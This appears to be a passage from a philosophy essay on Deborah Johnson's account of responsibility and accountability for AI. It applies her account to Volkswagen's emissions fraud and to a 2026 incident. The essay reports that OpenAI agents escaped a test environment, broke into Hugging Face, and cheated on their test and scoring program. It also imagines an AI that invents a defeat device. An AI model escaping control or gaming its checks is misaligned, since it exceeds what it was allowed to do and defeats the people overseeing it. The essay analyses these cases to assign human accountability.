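Johnson and Mario Verdicchio apply her approach to the Volkswagen emissions fraud in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018, in print 2019). In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that switched on emissions-reducing equipment when it detected an emissions test. On the road the software switched the equipment off, and emissions could rise to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Diesel Engine Vehicle Matters*. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, as the department reported in *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017).

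Johnson and Verdicchio describe the fraud as the joint work of users, designers and software. They count the top managers, who commissioned the work and set its goals, as the users. The engineers designed the software, and the software did the switching. All three were essential, but only the people had intentions, so only they can be responsible. The managers said the engineers had decided to cheat. Johnson and Verdicchio observe that even if this is true, the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to say they could not meet them.

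The engineers allegedly wrote the cheat on purpose, so this case does not test the control requirement. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive. The AI invents a defeat device. Responsibility then depends on what the managers, and the engineers who built the AI, had thought about illegal solutions. The managers might have asked for a system that solved problems by any means, or the engineers might have neglected to ask whether it had to obey the law. If one AI had built another, investigators would have to trace the device further back, to a human decision.

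Johnson and Verdicchio leave open who would be responsible in their imagined case. The case would be harder if the managers insisted on a lawful solution and the engineers built in legal constraints and tested them thoroughly, but the AI still found a way to cheat that nobody noticed. Investigators would then trace the fraud back to people who had done nothing wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio say that responsibility belongs with humans because holding people responsible motivates them to behave well. That is a good reason to make the company explain itself and perhaps pay, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

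Johnson is more cautious in this article than she was in 2006, when she wrote that computers could never be independent moral agents. She and Verdicchio still think it highly speculative that machines will have intentions, but they admit they have no decisive evidence against the possibility.

### Is it fair to make someone answer?

People can assign responsibility unfairly. A hospital could write into a junior technician's job description that she answers for every wrong diagnosis by a program she cannot inspect. If everyone came to share that expectation, she would seem to be accountable in Johnson's view. Matthias would object that the arrangement is unjust, and people's freedom to adopt it does not answer that objection. Johnson's 1992 essay on engineers offers a better answer, since she held there that a society must match responsibility with power. By that test, the managers who could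 have refused to buy the program should answer for its use, rather than the technician.

Strict liability is one kind of responsibility without control that people already accept. It might be fair to make the lift manufacturer pay for the missed meeting however careful it had been, because it profits from the lifts and can spread the cost across its customers. But payment may not be enough in Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. A state could compensate the soldiers' families, but Sparrow holds that the families are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

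Accountability requires less control than blame does. The officer who sent the aircraft could explain why she trusted it, what tests she had seen and what orders she gave, but not why it bombed those particular soldiers. If a learning lift makes someone miss a meeting, it is probably enough to explain why the building installed it, but after a massacre it is not enough to explain why the army used the aircraft. In that case, Johnson's premise that people choose which machines to build and use supports Sparrow's conclusion, because armies can refuse to use weapons whose decisions nobody can justify.

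The philosopher David Gunkel challenges the view that machines are only instruments that people use, and cites Johnson's work as an example of it. Drawing on Marx, he distinguishes a tool, which a worker uses, from a machine, which takes the worker's place. A driverless car replaces the driver, and in 2016 American road safety regulators told Google that they would interpret "driver" to mean its self-driving system. Gunkel also discusses two learning programs from that year. The designers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go player Lee Sedol, did not know what moves it would make. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter to post racist messages. The company first blamed those users, then apologised for the messages but accepted fault only for failing to anticipate the abuse.

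These examples damage Johnson's position less than they might seem to. She has never held that technology is neutral, and Gunkel agrees that neither program could answer for itself. People had to explain AlphaGo's moves. The public was entitled to ask whether Microsoft should have foreseen what users would teach a chatbot that learned from them, and the company's apology, though grudging, addressed that question. Gunkel also warns that holding developers responsible for unintended results could make them more cautious about releasing learning systems, though he grants that this might be a good thing. Johnson would presumably welcome some of that caution.

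His stronger objection is that spreading responsibility across people and machines, an approach he also finds in Johnson's 2006 article, lets those involved pass it to one another. After American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, for example, senior officials blamed a "few bad apples" in the lower ranks. Johnson's triad of user, designer and system helps investigators find the people who contributed, but it does not establish how much each person must answer for.

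Philosophers still disagree about what the gap consists of. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) reduces it to the problem of many hands and collective agency, while Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace it in *Responsibility gaps and technology* to how people think about responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) builds on work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), separates blame from accountability, and reaches a different conclusion about each.

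Khomkhunsorn agrees with Johnson that there is no gap in blame. Some harms are nobody's fault. When someone is to blame, indirect control is enough, so people who design or supervise a system can be culpable without directing everything it does. But Khomkhunsorn finds a gap in accountability, with largely psychological causes. People who work with reliable automation tend to trust it too much, stop watching for errors and lose their own skills. They come to feel that the machine is in charge and no longer think of its results as theirs.

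This finding is awkward for Johnson, because accountability as she describes it depends partly on people believing that they owe others an explanation. She expects a gap to arise only if people choose it, but they could also lose this belief without anyone deciding that they should. Doctors who approve a program's diagnoses for years, and hardly ever find a mistake, may stop regarding the diagnoses as their own, even if their job descriptions still make them responsible. Khomkhunsorn treats accountability as a moral skill that people keep up through practice. A hospital could give its doctors that practice by having them diagnose some cases before they see the program's answer and defend their conclusions to colleagues.

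## Algorithmic accountability as a social practice: Johnson's account from 2022 and its test in 2026

In her reply to Matthias, Johnson held that shared norms settle who must answer for a learning machine. She said less about how people come to share such norms. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson 2022) takes up that question for algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or leaves prison early. As its title suggests, she thinks accountability for algorithms is a practice that people are still working out.

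### Why transparency is not enough

An algorithm is a sequence of computational steps that turns an input into an output. In the public debate that Johnson describes, most people see opacity as the main problem. Loan officers and applicants usually cannot follow the program that scores the applicants, and, as Matthias had stressed, even the designers may not understand a program that learned from data. Transparency then seems to be the solution, because people behave better when others can see what they are doing. Designers who had to show how their algorithms work would presumably release fewer dangerous or biased ones. Many writers equate transparency with accountability, and some engineers now design algorithms that generate explanations of their own operations.

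Johnson thinks this is partly right but much too narrow. Information helps only if people get it in a form they can use, and it is unclear what counts as an adequate explanation, or for whom. Secrecy laws may allow a company to withhold its methods, and even a company that discloses much chooses what to leave out. Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant the whole program and its training data, and she finds an expert who can read them. She still would not know whether the bank or the software company must answer for the rejection, by what standard, or what happens if the answer is poor.

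In a 2017 policy statement that Johnson quotes, the ACM encourages institutions to explain their algorithms. It also holds them responsible for algorithmic decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms work. This second principle is much closer to Johnson's own view.

A forum may still need technical information before it can judge. A city that suspects a parole program of racial bias needs the error rates for different groups, and perhaps the training data, to tell whether the designers were careless. Johnson accepts that transparency can help people hold designers to account. She also mentions that testers can look for bias without fully understanding a program, though their methods are not foolproof. Her criticism of the debate stands, but the norms she wants would have to include technical ones, such as rules about what designers must record and who may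 inspect it.

### From a relationship to a practice

Johnson starts from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum may question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. In court, the defendant is the actor and the judge or jury is the forum. Someone who gives away a friend's secret is also an actor, and the friend, as the forum, can demand an explanation and end the friendship if it is a bad one.

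Bovens describes practices that already work, in which both sides believe the actor owes an explanation. In the Volkswagen scandal, even the company agreed that it owed one. Johnson is interested in cases where the two sides disagree. A president may think the public has no right to an explanation, or a factory may refuse to tell residents what chemicals it releases into their water because no law requires it to. If accountability required a shared belief, the president and the factory could escape it by denying that they owed an explanation.

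She therefore treats accountability as a practice that can be more or less developed, in which people ask for an explanation, listen to it, question it and impose sanctions when appropriate. A dispute over whether the factory owes the residents an answer may be a sign that such a practice is beginning. The residents' demand also helps create the duty to answer, because it puts pressure on the factory and spreads the belief that an answer is due. Johnson calls this the performative side of accountability. Companies contribute to it even when they dodge the question, for example by reporting on their charitable work instead of their pollution, because they still act as if the public were entitled to a report.

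She may be too hopeful about this, because a public that keeps receiving evasive reports could learn to expect nothing better. Johnson's own example of an evasive performance is Richard Nixon, who said of the Watergate break-in that he was responsible but not to blame. She also allows that, in principle, any group that believes it is owed an explanation can be a forum. An online crowd demanding a researcher's private messages would qualify, yet the researcher surely owes it nothing. A demand can start an argument about whether a duty should exist, but cannot settle it. Johnson's view that accountability exists to constrain power helps settle it, since the factory has power over the residents' water, whereas the researcher has hardly any over the crowd.

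### Bridges and algorithms

When a bridge collapses, the public expects the authorities to explain why. Suppose investigators find that a beam failed. If the beam was flawed, its manufacturer must answer under the standards for making beams. If it was sound but too small, the design engineers must show how they calculated its dimensions. The contractor answers for installing the beam, and whoever controlled the use of the bridge answers for letting too much weight onto it. Each party answers under different norms, and the investigators can ask precise questions because those norms existed before the collapse.

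She then asks four questions about algorithms. Who are the actors and forums? What beliefs and norms do they share? Where and how do they perform accountability? What sanctions do they threaten or impose? The answers were not obvious in 2022, which she takes as evidence that the practice was only beginning. She therefore asks instead what the actors, forums, norms, performances and sanctions should be.

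For Johnson, the main actors are the people and organisations that design algorithms and those that use them, such as banks and parole boards. An algorithm cannot be an actor, because it has no effect without people. In the parole case, some people write the program, others compile the database of prisoners, and board members act on the resulting scores. Nor can an algorithm have beliefs or obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Engineers may design one to generate explanations, but Johnson considers talk of its "obligation" to explain only a playful use of language. Designers and users can respond to the threat of sanctions, and they have the power that accountability is meant to limit. Because many of them are large organisations, she expects some accountability practices to apply to whole companies and others to the individuals and groups inside them.

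Johnson and Verdicchio take a similar approach in *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023), a short article in *Communications of the ACM*. They question the equation "Ethics + AI = Ethical AI", which seems to require ethics and AI to be the same kind of thing. They ask whether ethics is computational and whether social conventions and practices could connect ethics and AI.

The largest forum is everyone whom algorithmic decisions might affect. In practice the press, professional bodies and activist groups often act for them, and Johnson wants more forums of this kind. She thinks the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal to review disasters involving algorithms would create an important one.

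Johnson finds norms most lacking. The engineer Missy Cummings had identified points at which designers must use judgement, such as choosing the data, deciding when a model is accurate and weighting its features. Johnson sees a missing norm at each one. Teachers and researchers pass on some informal norms, but not in a form that the public can use to hold anyone accountable. Norms for using algorithms need even more attention, because organisations seem to adopt algorithms as they see fit. In 1995, Johnson and Mulvey asked designers to articulate standards, but 27 years later outsiders still had little to appeal to.

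Johnson leaves open where accountability should take place and what the sanctions should be, because both depend on which norms and actors society settles on. But sanctions can also come before norms. A court that can award damages may push an industry to write down what careful work requires. Johnson herself observes that industries often adopt standards to fend off regulation.

### Good reasons and public decisions

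Norms must also determine which explanations are good enough, a question Johnson raises but does not answer. Binns (2017) had already proposed an answer in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He mentions online lenders that judge borrowers partly by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Suppose a bank rejects someone on these grounds and explains exactly how it did so. The bank might say that the measures predict who will repay, and the applicant might reply that bad typing does not cause anyone to default. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always apply, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can reject even an accurate and ethically responsible system.

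Binns draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Under this standard, a letting agency could not defend a program that had learned religious bias from landlords' past decisions, and a tenant who used to benefit from that bias could not reasonably object when the designers removed it.

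Johnson's account needs something like public reason, because shared norms can be unjust, as in the case of the hospital's junior technician, and public reason gives people grounds to criticise them. It helps less with the bank, because reasonable people disagree about whether a correlation justifies refusing a loan, and Binns does not specify the common principles.

Binns is more helpful on opacity. He suggests that if a bank can say only that a neural network produced the decision, people may decide its justification "fails by default". Sometimes a system's goal also matters more than its inner workings. For example, knowing whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results may be more useful than knowing how it ranks them. In both cases the public can question the people who chose the system and its goal, and Johnson wants attention to go to those people.

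The philosophers Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim want the public involved earlier. Their 2020 essay in *Boston Review* calls for democratic oversight of AI by "all members of society", according to The Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay*. Johnson thinks they see accountability as something that happens only after harm. She replies that public decisions made before deployment supply the norms that accountability needs, so they are not exactly an alternative to it. For example, if a city bans algorithms from parole decisions, an official who uses one anyway has to answer for breaking the ban.

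Her reply is sound, but the disagreement is smaller than she suggests. Downes, in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, quotes a passage in which they ask for "both an ex ante and an ex post perspective", meaning before and after deployment. But they insist that society as a whole must first be able to ask whether to use AI in a given area at all, or later accountability will not reflect the concerns of those it affects most. Johnson thinks norms can also develop from the demands people make after something goes wrong. This does not require the public to foresee every danger, but some people may be hurt before the norms exist.

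Some binding norms do exist. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Johnson reads this as a right to an explanation, though Binns notes that scholars disagree on this. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further by banning some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk uses were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical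 safety incidents.

### Who answers for the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November "to hold it accountable", as The News International reported in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Johnson wrote her four questions four years before the break-in, so applying them to this case goes beyond her article.

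To start with the actors, in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta names two organisations, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for up to a hundred further defendants, but he names no engineer or manager. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. Johnson would also look to the designer and the user, which were the same company here. Her bridge example suggests going further, to the people who built the test environment, approved its use and monitored it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. Investigators could ask whose job it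 was to follow that up.

Several groups with very different powers have asked OpenAI for answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter objected that future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill and suggested that the law should require inquiries into serious incidents.

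METR could supply evidence to a forum, but it could not impose consequences on OpenAI. The state has more power, and Bonta issued subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Both sides seem to accept that the company owes the state some explanation, but disagree about how much. Johnson would expect this disagreement in a practice that is still taking shape.

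The norms in the case are rather general. Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which specifies how secure a test environment must be. He relies partly on OpenAI's own statements, alleging that it promised the public strict controls and then broke its internal policies. A company's promises can serve as norms, but weak ones, because the company can reduce its accountability by promising less.

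*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply, in which a spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The programmers Nissenbaum described said something similar when they called bugs natural hazards. If every lab has the problem, perhaps nobody knows how to prevent it, or perhaps they all test carelessly. It is hard to tell which without a standard for careful testing, and a court may have to work one out after the event.

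OpenAI has performed accountability in public by publishing a technical report, letting METR's investigators in and creating a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI reflected little in the technical report on its own decisions and safety culture. On Johnson's account, even an incomplete report strengthens the public's claim to an explanation. But the public most needs OpenAI to explain those decisions.

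Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also seeks repayment of money that others lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each of those as one violation, each defendant would owe a little over $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A judge might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably constrain it more than the penalties would. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

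### Questioning the agents

METR's investigators studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. Soon after the break-in, METR had urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

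Johnson's reasons for excluding algorithms as actors are somewhat weaker now than in 2022, when she could say that algorithms were incapable of explaining their behaviour or responding to questions. Agents now write out reasoning as they work, and people can ask a model why it did something. Its answers may be wrong or misleading, but investigators can learn a good deal from them, so it is too quick to dismiss the idea that algorithms could be actors as wordplay.

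Still, an agent can provide evidence without owing anyone an explanation. When a bridge collapses, engineers examine the broken beam to find out who made a mistake, and nobody thinks the beam is accountable. An agent's reasoning is much richer evidence, but it can serve the same purpose by leading investigators to the people who chose the training, the test and the safeguards. Switching off the main model involved did not make it accountable either. OpenAI deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it also meant that METR's team could not question the model.

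METR's proposal fits Johnson's view well because it also covers how training and deployment produced the agents' motives. The August inquiry was narrower, leaving out OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents from training. It could show how the agents tried to cheat, but the public also needs to know who decided that the test was safe enough to run.
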